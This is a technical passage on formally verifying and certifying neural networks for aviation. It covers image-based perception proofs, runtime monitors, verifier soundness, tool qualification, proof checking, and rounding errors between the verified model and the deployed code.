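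A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels already has 4,096 inputs. Halving the range of each pixel once would produce 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ pieces, or about 10¹²³³. Verifying the whole range of pixel values at once is no solution either, because nearly all of those arrays look like static, and no requirement specifies an output for static. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, contrast this with an aircraft's position and heading, for which engineers can easily state a range. (Sydney Katz led this work. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

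An image depends on the state s of the aircraft, meaning its position and orientation, and on everything else, such as light, weather and dirt on the lens. If ξ stands for everything else, the camera is a function

x = C(s, ξ),

and the requirement should hold for every s and ξ in the ODD. Nobody has a formula for C, so each of the methods below replaces the camera, or the images it produces, with something that does have one. Under DO-333, the applicant would have to justify that replacement as an assumption of the analysis.

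### Changes to a sampled image

The most common method is to prove local robustness around a real image x₀, letting each pixel change by up to ε to allow for noise. The applicant doesn't have to define what a runway looks like, because x₀ is a picture of one. The applicant must justify the assumption that ε covers the camera's noise, which engineers can measure. However, the proof does not cover an image taken one metre to the left or an hour later, because either change would alter many pixels by far more than noise does.

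Other changes affect all the pixels together and depend on a single number α. A brightness change adds α to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. The verifier can split the range of α into a thousand pieces if necessary, however many pixels the image has. Engineers can put blur into the same form by blending the image with a fully blurred copy B:

x = (1 − α)x₀ + αB, with α between 0 and 1.

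Rotation, which occurs when the aircraft rolls, is harder because pixel values do not change in proportion to the angle. A point 50 pixels from the image centre moves by about 0.9 pixels per degree, so a pixel at the edge of a white marking can go from dark to white within about a degree. The verifier has to bound these values, and its bounds are tight only over small ranges of angle, so it might have to work through the full range a tenth of a degree at a time.

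Here the applicant also has to show that the formula describes the real effect. The brightness formula probably doesn't, because it brightens every pixel equally, whereas sunlight also casts shadows and may saturate the sensor where there is white paint. Engineers could photograph the same scene in different light, measure the formula's error, and allow for it as extra pixel noise.

### Runway key points

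In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) applied noise, brightness and contrast changes to the input images of a network that Boeing had trained for landing. The network locates 16 key points in an image: the four runway corners and twelve points on the runway's painted markings. Engineers know where these points are on the ground, so a standard geometric method called Perspective-n-Point can calculate the aircraft's position and orientation (its pose) from where they appear in the image.

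The network has 75 layers and about two million parameters. Software first shrinks each photograph from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to a grey image of 112 by 112, which leaves 12,544 inputs. For each key point, the network scores every pixel, and the highest-scoring pixel is the predicted location. The researchers tried to prove that none of the 16 locations changes. They extended a verifier called Venus to handle this type of network and ran it on 20 randomly chosen images, with a time limit of three hours.

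| Change | Maximum size | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one grey level of an ordinary camera is about 0.004. A brightness change of 0.05 is then about 13 grey levels, so the proofs for 16 images cover a change that could easily occur in practice.

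The noise results are much weaker. If the camera's noise is about one grey level and the software averages roughly 1,000 camera pixels into each pixel of the small image, the remaining noise would be about 0.0001, which is 10,000 times the radius at which the researchers could prove stability. They published no results between that radius and 0.001, so it is unknown whether the network is stable at realistic noise levels. The verifier did better when only small patches around the key points could change. With patches of size 2, it proved the property for all 20 images at a radius of 0.01, but with patches of size 64 it failed for all of them.

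Like other local robustness properties, this one does not require correct outputs, so a network that placed all 16 points on the wrong runway could pass. It is also stricter than a landing requires, because a single key point that moves by one pixel counts as a failure even if the calculated pose hardly changes. To derive a requirement from the system, engineers would start with the largest acceptable pose error and work back to limits on the key points.

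*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) takes this approach and includes the pose calculation in the analysis. The paper criticises earlier work on key points for covering only very slight perturbations. Its own input set is the convex hull of several images, which contains every weighted average of them. This works well for fog, since the average of a clear image and a foggy one looks like thinner fog, but badly for movement, since averaging two images taken from different positions gives two faint runways instead of one runway in between. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies the key points jointly instead of one at a time, because the pose depends on how their errors combine. If all 16 points shift one pixel left, the pose changes differently than if half of them shift right.

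### Runway bounding boxes

A landing system may first run a detector that draws a rectangle around the runway. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, a study by Airbus and the French laboratory ONERA, measured the quality of this rectangle by its overlap with the true one:

IoU = area of the intersection / area of the union.

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the rectangles do not overlap. The property required IoU to stay at or above 0.5 for every changed version of an image. Because IoU compares the output with the true rectangle, a proof of this property shows that the output is roughly right, which a proof of the key point property does not.

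The proof first uses an existing tool to compute a range for each side of the predicted rectangle, then a new method to compute the lowest IoU within those ranges. Suppose the true runway fills a square with sides of 10, and each side of the prediction can be off by up to 1 in either direction. Interval arithmetic puts the intersection between 64 and 100 and the union between 64 and 180, so it can guarantee only an IoU of 64/180, or about 0.36. But no single rectangle gives both values, because an intersection of 64 requires the smallest possible rectangle and a union of 180 requires the largest.

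Cohen and colleagues avoided this by proving that IoU never decreases when one side moves towards its true position. The lowest IoU must therefore occur with every side at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 rectangles to check. The lowest IoU in the example is 0.64, so the property holds.

The test used a small network and 40 synthetic images of one airport in Reykjavík, all in clear weather and at 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. Each image had 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gave the network 196,608 inputs. The table shows the share of rectangles for which each method proved the property.

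| Change | Size | Interval arithmetic | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Pixel noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The better calculation made a large difference with no change to the network. But on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is only a tenth of a grey level, and a brightness change of 0.008 is two grey levels.

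The threshold of 0.5 is also generous, since it accepts a rectangle that contains the runway and has twice its area. That may be accurate enough for cropping the image before a second network looks for key points, but not for steering. Cohen and colleagues found that their network was unstable when the aircraft was too far away. They leave open from what distance the detector should be stable and which threshold the system needs.

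They also combined their results with those of Kouvaros and colleagues to estimate what a complete pipeline could tolerate. For pixel noise, they took the smaller of the two radii, 0.00000001, and called this combination naive. One problem is that the first network crops the image for the second. If noise shifts the crop rectangle slightly, the second network receives a different crop rather than a noisy copy of the same one, so its proof does not apply.

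### A camera model built from geometry

Proofs around sampled images can't show that an aircraft will land safely, because each covers only one moment. A closed-loop proof needs to know which images the camera can produce from every position along the way. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, calculated this from the geometry of an ideal pinhole camera. A point that is x metres to the side and z metres ahead appears

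F x / z

pixels from the centre of the image, where F is the focal length in pixels.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry wanted to express the camera as a ReLU network, so that they could join it to the controller and verify the two as one. A ReLU network can't divide by z exactly. They therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image, instead of by distances in metres. What remains is to decide which pixels each edge passes through. An edge crosses one side of a pixel if the two ends of each line lie on opposite sides of the other, so the test only has to compare signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign if

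|a + b| = |a| + |b|,

and since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), ReLU neurons can carry out this test exactly. It takes 68 neurons per pixel for each edge, or about 35,000 for both edges in an image of 16 by 16 pixels.

The combined network takes the aircraft's state as input and outputs a pitch command, so the property can be stated without reference to images. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the states into 4,096 regions and calculated how much the command can vary in each without the aircraft reaching a chosen unsafe state. They then used a verifier to check that the network stays within that limit. This took 76 seconds per region on average, so all the regions would take about three and a half days. The analysis covered the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

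The stated assumptions are that the runway consists of two white lines on a black background, the image has no noise, the aircraft flies straight towards the runway at constant speed, and there is no wind. Engineers could justify the geometry by calibrating the camera, but not the empty background, since real images contain grass, painted markings and shadows. They could add conventional software that reduces each photograph to the runway's edges, but they would have to show that this software always finds them.

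### A learned image generator

Katz and colleagues studied a neural network controller that keeps a Cessna 208B near the centre of a runway as it taxis at 5 metres per second. A camera on the right wing takes images, and software reduces each one to 8 by 16 grey pixels before the controller reads it. Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that had learned to produce realistic images.

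The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces images while another tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two "latent" numbers, which account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Verification tools could not handle the generator, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate it. Joining this simpler network to the controller reduced the number of inputs from 128 to four.

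The analysis divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering commands possible in each. It proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states, but was inconclusive for states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

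These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To check how well these match the simulator's images, the researchers computed the distance from each of the 10,000 training images to the nearest generated one. Few of the distances would be exactly zero, so the proof may not cover even the training images. Engineers could close this gap by also allowing pixel noise around each generated image, which the researchers left for future work. The researchers also narrowed the range of the latent numbers because values near the ends often produced flawed images. They found that this barely affected the match, but an authority would want to see that evidence, since a narrower range also makes the property easier to prove.

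Suppose engineers add the noise margin, then collect 10,000 new images in service and find that the margin covers all of them. If the images are independent, the engineers can say with 99.9% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,450 images falls outside the margin. An aircraft that takes one image a second records 600 during a ten-minute taxi, so the engineers could not rule out an uncovered image every two or three trips. One such image may do no harm, but the proof does not guarantee what the controller does with it.

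The analysis of the joined networks is formal in DO-333's sense. However, the assumption that the generator covers the camera's images is based on a sample, and running the verifier longer would not strengthen that assumption. The sample was also narrow, since it came from 200 metres of one simulated runway and did not include other weather or times of day.

Later work has improved the generators and the proofs. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the latent numbers with physical quantities such as lighting. An engineer can compare a range of lighting conditions with the ODD, whereas a latent number between −0.8 and 0.8 has no clear meaning. Their generator reproduced the taxiing images more accurately than the original GAN, with 50,000 parameters instead of 2.76 million.

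They ran their proofs on a car that brakes for an obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. With an earlier grey-image generator, they proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells of starting distances and speeds safe and found collisions in the other 3,464. Most of these collisions were probably not caused by the network, since the car's braking limits imply that even full braking could not stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states. A previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With their own generator for colour images, they decided over 80% of the cells. They state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

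### Error rates in place of the camera and network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed images from the proof. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that reads 360-by-200-pixel colour images and estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline and its heading error. They sorted these estimates into a few categories and counted how often the category was correct on 11,108 images. The results for heading were as follows.

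| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a random estimate with probabilities that depend on the true state, the controller responds to the estimate, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker calculates the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees from it within a set number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network does not affect the calculation, because the model contains only the network's error rates.

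The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so the model assigns that error zero probability. With 99.9% confidence, the data show only that it happens less than 0.33% of the time. The researchers also computed confidence intervals that account for sample size, but this computation was too slow beyond four steps and excluded transitions that never occurred in the data.

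They also explicitly assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change over time. The model also treats each error as independent of the one before, which is harder to justify. Under that assumption, if the aircraft is heading right, the chance of three "straight" estimates in a row is 0.377³, or about 5%. But if a shadow that stays in view for several seconds causes the errors, the chance could be close to 38%. Separate error rates for each condition would help, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) introduces them because a single set had given overly imprecise results.

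An analysis of this kind gives a probability of failure, which is useful in a safety assessment but does not show that a requirement always holds. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids probabilities by assuming that the perception network can make any error, then working out which errors the rest of the system cannot tolerate. This gives a requirement that the network must meet for the aircraft to stay safe, but someone still has to show that the network meets it.

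### Stability proofs or failure statistics

An applicant might instead rely on statistics. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, recommend treating a vision network as a black box and estimating its probability of failure across the ODD. They argue that formal verifiers do not scale to real aerospace models, and that most of the methods cover pixel noise but not changes in properties such as brightness and scale. The Boeing results from the same year weaken the objection about scaling and partly answer the one about coverage, but no proof so far covers the full range of conditions in which a camera has to work.

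In one example, failing to detect the runway is a level C failure, which may happen at most once in 10,000 approaches. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 69,000 independent approaches without a failure, which is feasible in simulation if the simulator is realistic enough. For a catastrophic (level A) failure, where the limit is one in a billion, it would take almost seven billion. Statistical evidence may therefore be enough at level C, the highest level that the first standard will cover, but it is much harder to obtain at level A.

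Proofs about images have a clearer use in showing stability, however, which a low failure rate does not establish. A proof about noise added to a real image supports EASA's stability objective, LM-12, without needing an image generator or a definition of a runway. The published radii for pixel noise are too small to cover realistic noise, but the brightness and contrast results come closer to realistic changes and could also support the robustness objective, LM-13.

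Generator-based proofs are better suited to system requirements such as "the aircraft stays on the runway". In a safety argument, an applicant could present the proof separately from the statistical evidence for the generator, so that the authority can judge that evidence by itself.

### Checking the assumptions in flight

Software can check some assumptions about images in the same way it checks that a sensor reading is in range. For example, it can easily measure an image's average brightness and stop using the network if the brightness is outside the range in the ODD. Checking whether a generator could have produced an image is harder, because it requires a difficult search for the nearest generated image.

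Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns of neuron activation in the network that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and tested a check that rejected images producing those patterns. About 82% of the images passed. Among these, TaxiNet chose the right heading category 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the right position category 66% of the time, up from 62%. These modest gains lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway.

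After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after too many rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about 3 times in 100 million. A persistent cause such as glare would make such runs far more common, so the applicant also has to show that the aircraft can stop safely without the network.

Another kind of monitor checks the network's output for consistency. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that aircraft already use for satellite navigation. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but the pose has only six unknowns, so the system can partly check the coordinates against each other. If no pose fits them all well, at least one is probably wrong and the system can reject the measurement.

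The method also computes a protection level, a limit that the pose error should exceed only with a specified small probability, even if a fault goes undetected. If this level is greater than the error the operation can tolerate, the crew or the autopilot has to use other instruments. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, and conventional software can carry it out. It assumes that normal errors follow a Gaussian distribution and that faults come from a fixed list. Without such a list, the protection level would be infinite, because some combinations of errors fit a wrong pose perfectly. For instance, if the network identified a parallel taxiway as the runway, all four corners could be consistent with each other, and only a comparison with another source, such as satellite navigation, would reveal the mistake.

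## Whether the verification tools are sound

A verifier can be sound in three senses. Its method is sound if a mathematical argument shows that the method never proves a false property. The program is sound if it implements that method without bugs. The arithmetic is sound if rounding never causes the verifier to prove a false property. A published theorem about the method does not guarantee that the program or the arithmetic is sound.

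As Brown and colleagues explained, DO-333 deals directly only with the verification method, and the applicant has to justify that the method is sound. Published proofs supply most of that justification for linear relaxation and for branch and bound. Bugs and rounding errors in the tool fall under tool qualification. DO-178C sets the criteria for qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, describes the work required.

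### Qualifying a verifier

DO-178C requires an applicant to qualify a tool that replaces or automates part of the process, unless someone verifies the tool's output. It distinguishes three criteria:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a code generator, because they could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers verification tools that could miss an error, if the applicant also uses their output to justify reducing some other verification or development activity.
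- Criterion 3 covers verification tools that could miss an error but replace only the activity they automate.

The criterion and the software's design assurance level together determine a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| DAL | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
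| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier only reads the network, so criterion 1 does not apply. The choice between criteria 2 and 3 depends on whether the applicant uses the proof to skip other work. Suppose a proof shows that the cruise altitude network never recommends a level above the ceiling. Criterion 3 applies if the applicant uses the proof only to verify that requirement on the trained model, but criterion 2 probably applies if the applicant also drops some tests of the object code because of the proof.

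The difference matters only at levels A and B, which the first rules for neural networks exclude. If the authorities apply this scheme to learning assurance, a verifier will need to be qualified only to TQL-5 for now.

At TQL-5, the applicant can treat the tool as a black box. The applicant documents what the tool must do and in what environment, tests that it does so, and records the exact version. Airbus did much the same for Caveat under DO-178B. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed, including detailed tool requirements and tests against them, which a university group is unlikely to have written.

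Even TQL-5 is awkward for a research tool that changes every year. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN runs on CPUs or GPUs, in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and needs the commercial optimiser Gurobi for some problems. Its developers also publish a competition version, which they say is only for reproducing the competition results. An applicant would have to choose one version and configuration and freeze them along with the supporting libraries.

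The applicant would also have to state which types of layer, activation function and property the tool may handle, and test it on problems of each type with known answers. To adopt a newer version, the applicant would have to analyse the changes and repeat the affected tests. Keeping the old version avoids that work, but someone still has to check whether newly reported bugs affect completed proofs.

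Qualification at TQL-5 does not involve examining how a tool was developed, so Vibecheck, the competition entry written with an AI coding tool, would face the same requirements as any other verifier. It gave no incorrect answers in the 2026 competition, unlike most of its rivals.

### Wrong answers in the competition

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect in the main track.

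| Tool | Incorrect answers | Where they occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | 17 of the 24 problem sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in a test of soundness |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in handwritten digits, 3 in collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
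| CORA | 1 | Networks built from logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | A test of soundness |

These counts overstate the number of false proofs because they include missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its result partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples Agate reported.

The counts may also leave out false proofs. If one tool reports that a property holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers count the answer as correct. SobolBox, whose positive verdicts are unsound by design, received credit for nine proofs about image generators, one more than any sound tool. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties of the small vision transformers hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody has shown that ACT is wrong, but in 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for every property in a vision transformer benchmark,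 and these later turned out to be unsound.

### Planted counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known faults to test verifiers. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a narrow margin while classifying the inputs around them correctly. They then attacked the networks with strong search methods and kept only the faults that the searches missed, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Each counterexample disproves a property of its network, so a verifier that reports that the property holds must contain an error.

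Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs, reporting that a property held when a counterexample existed. Ten properties with hidden counterexamples came from two networks that use average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging small windows of it. When set to split on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported that all ten properties held. Marabou's 2023 version gave false proofs for 29 of 30 properties in three other networks. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it could not run the vision transformers.

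The pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. The library treated the averaging window as if it always moved by its own width, so it computed wrong bounds, without warning, for networks that used a different step. The underlying method was sound, and the developers have since fixed the bug in its implementation. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

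An applicant who accepts a proof only when two verifiers agree would have to check that the tools share no important component. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the faulty library, so comparing their results would not have helped here. Several competition entries use Gurobi or auto_LiRPA.

Limiting what the tool may be used for is a better defence. Plain ReLU networks, with fully connected or convolutional layers and no pooling, contained 137 of the hidden counterexamples, and no verifier gave a false proof for these networks. Many of the small aviation networks are of this kind. An applicant could qualify a verifier for them alone and include planted counterexamples in the tests. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version for the 2025 competition in which every property was false, so any claimed proof indicated a bug. In the 2026 version, five tools each received credit for 14 proofs, so it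 probably contains some true properties as well.

ACT has a further safeguard that other tools could copy. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it computed. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but passing the check does not prove that the bounds are correct.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the 32-bit format common in machine learning, keeps about seven. Near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number, so adding 1 has no effect:

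(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Both sums are 1 on paper. Now consider a network with one neuron,

y = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸, with x between 0 and 1.

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so the requirement y ≤ 0.5 is false. Single-precision interval arithmetic rounds the neuron's output, x + 10⁸, to exactly 10⁸ for every x. It therefore gives y = 0 for every x and wrongly "proves" the requirement. Running the network in the same arithmetic would not expose the mistake, because it also gives 0. A computer that combined the constants 10⁸ and −10⁸ before adding x would give 1 for x = 1.

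Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a large network needs millions of operations, and each can add a small error. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) warns, citing work by Jia and Rinard, that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the neuron's upper bound becomes 10⁸ + 8 and the range of y becomes [0, 8]. That range is far too wide, but it contains the true one, so the verifier no longer proves the false requirement. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point numbers on ordinary processors, but they don't say this for graphics processors, which PyRAT uses for larger networks. Double precision, with about 16 digits, makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate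 them.

An applicant could also prove a slightly stricter requirement, such as a tolerance of 269 feet where the system allows 270. This works if someone can show that rounding errors never add up to a foot.

Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right under the rules. In 2026, the input had to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output missed its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

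### Proofs that a small program can check

Testing a verifier can show that it is usually right. Another approach is to have the verifier produce a proof for each positive verdict and have a much simpler program check it. Bugs in the verifier are then acceptable, as long as the checker rejects the faulty proofs.

The basic ingredient is a result called Farkas' lemma. Consider two constraints:

x − 2y ≥ 1

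4y − 2x ≥ 0

Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives 0 ≥ 2, so no x and y satisfy both. The multipliers 2 and 1 form a certificate. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare, and doesn't need to know how the multipliers were found. By Farkas' lemma, every finite set of linear constraints with no solution has such a certificate.

The lemma applies to a ReLU network once the verifier has fixed each ReLU as active or inactive. In the two-neuron network from earlier, x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the output is −2x₂ when both neurons are active. A counterexample with y ≤ −0.3 would have to satisfy

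y + 2x₂ = 0, y ≤ −0.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.1.

Adding the second constraint to twice the third gives y + 2x₂ ≤ −0.1, which contradicts the first. This rules out one case. The whole proof is a tree that branches wherever the verifier split on a neuron, and each branch ends in its own contradiction.

The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and property, and that each split covers both the active and the inactive case. It also confirms that any intermediate bounds follow from an agreed list of rules, and that the contradiction at the end of each branch is valid. Checking the splits is essential because a verifier that omitted one case could still supply valid contradictions for all the others.

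Slightly inaccurate multipliers often do no harm, because every variable has known bounds. If rounding leaves a term such as 0.001x₁ uncancelled, and x₁ is at most 0.9 in absolute value, the term can contribute at most 0.0009, which is too little to close the gap of 0.1 in the example.

### Proof production in Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tried it on 180 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 of them held. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million branch ends in the proofs. One rejection leaves a proof incomplete, and the 77 were spread over 16 properties, so 97 of the 113 proofs passed in full.

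The researchers gave the 77 failed branches to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts had therefore all been right, although some of its reasoning was wrong. An applicant could use the same two-step procedure if cvc5 also produced proofs for the checker.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. The researchers had to switch off several of Marabou's techniques for tightening bounds because proof production did not yet support them, so the slowdown is probably larger when compared with Marabou running with those techniques on.

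The first checker, which was part of Marabou, was not fully trustworthy itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it was written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its core applies Farkas' lemma correctly. They also proved some of the properties needed to show that it handles splits and intermediate bounds correctly, but left full certification to future work. The new checker is more reliable than the original but slower.

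Exact checking need not be slow in principle. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a certificate grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. The number of branches is the greater problem.

Researchers have recently tried to shorten the proofs. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in progress on two-part proofs. The first part proves the property for a simplified network, and the second proves that the simplified network's outputs include all those of the original. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and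 checking proofs.

Even so, few verifiers produce proofs so far.

### Whether qualifying the checker is enough

Under DO-178C, an applicant doesn't have to qualify a tool whose output someone verifies. If a qualified checker accepts every proof, the verifier that found the proofs should need no qualification, and the applicant could switch to a new version of the verifier each year without retesting it. The checker is far better suited to qualification because it is small and seldom needs to change. At TQL-4, the applicant could also give the checker the detailed requirements that a university verifier lacks.

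This argument holds only if the checker covers every step from the network file to the final result. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording a proof, and Isac and colleagues had not yet extended their method to that step. If the simplification wrongly narrowed the range of an input, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The same could happen when a program translates the network into constraints. If a proof-producing verifier made auto_LiRPA's mistake about pooling at this step, every later step could be correct and the checker would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the checker has to build the constraints itself from the original network and property files.

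It also has to read those files correctly. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no precise syntax, so each team wrote its own reader, and the readers differed in small ways. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made readers in several programming languages. An applicant could qualify one of these readers along with the checker.

With these additions, qualifying the checker alone should suffice for small ReLU networks such as those for ACAS Xu or cruise altitude. A false verdict would get through only if the checker accepted a faulty proof, and engineers can examine a small checker much more thoroughly than a verifier that relies on a graphics processor and a commercial optimiser. The applicant would still have to justify the formula and its assumptions, but no verifier can do that either.

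Producing proofs is not yet practical for large image networks, so the applicant would have to qualify the verifier itself. TQL-5 allows this, but it relies on a finite set of tests to justify a tool meant to cover what tests miss. Authorities accepted this for Caveat, but Airbus had used Caveat for years on one kind of code, and a verifier that its developers rewrite every year has no comparable record.

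## From the verified model to the code on the aircraft

A verifier usually reads a network from a model file and assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the aircraft's computer runs compiled code that rounds results. Even if the verifier is fully trusted, the applicant therefore has to show that the proved property still holds for that code.

DO-333's property preservation objective covers the last step, from source code to object code. AdaCore lists it as objective FM9 in Table FM.A-7 and calls it an open topic. One approach extends a study that applicants already carry out at level A, in which engineers look for object code they cannot trace to the source. After a proof, they also have to check the object code they can trace, since no unit tests have run it.

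The other approach, running integration tests with the proved contracts compiled in, suits only network properties that a program can check in a single run, such as "the output is below the ceiling." Stability compares the outputs for two inputs, so a single run is not enough to check it.

### The steps between the file and the aircraft

A network also goes through several steps that ordinary source code does not, and most of them can change its output.

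| Step | What can change |
| --- | --- |
| Export from the training software to an exchange format | The meaning of an operation, if the two define it differently |
| Quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits) | Every weight and every intermediate value |
| Operator fusion (merging successive operations into one) | The rounding, since a merged operation may round once instead of twice |
| Code generation | The order of operations, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh |
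| Compilation | Which intermediate values keep extra digits |
| Execution on parallel hardware | The order of additions, sometimes from one run to the next |

Because a computer rounds after each addition, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, as in the earlier example with 10⁸. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this in *No Soundness in the Real World* to build networks that behave well in one computing environment and badly in another. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron whose output depends on how the computer adds numbers. In the chosen environment, that output makes the network give wrong answers.

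One version read 98.11% of the digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of additions. With the same software on the same graphics processor, it scored 0.11% when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on these networks. All eight missed the faults that depended on precision and the hardest of three faults that depended on order. The verifiers were sound for the network computed in exact arithmetic, which can behave differently from the network that actually runs.

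Training is very unlikely to produce such a neuron by accident, and the hardest fault never triggered in the environments the researchers tried. For an applicant who trains the network in-house, the result is mainly a warning that a proof about real numbers does not by itself limit what the deployed code does. Szász and colleagues also point out that if the environment always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier that follows that order with the same precision and rounding is sound for the deployed network.

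Airborne software can meet that condition more easily than most software. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) explain that ordinary deployment software assigns work to processors at run time. For aircraft, they want the memory allocation and the order of operations fixed in advance, partly so that engineers can calculate the worst-case running time.

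### Whether a model file is a formal notation

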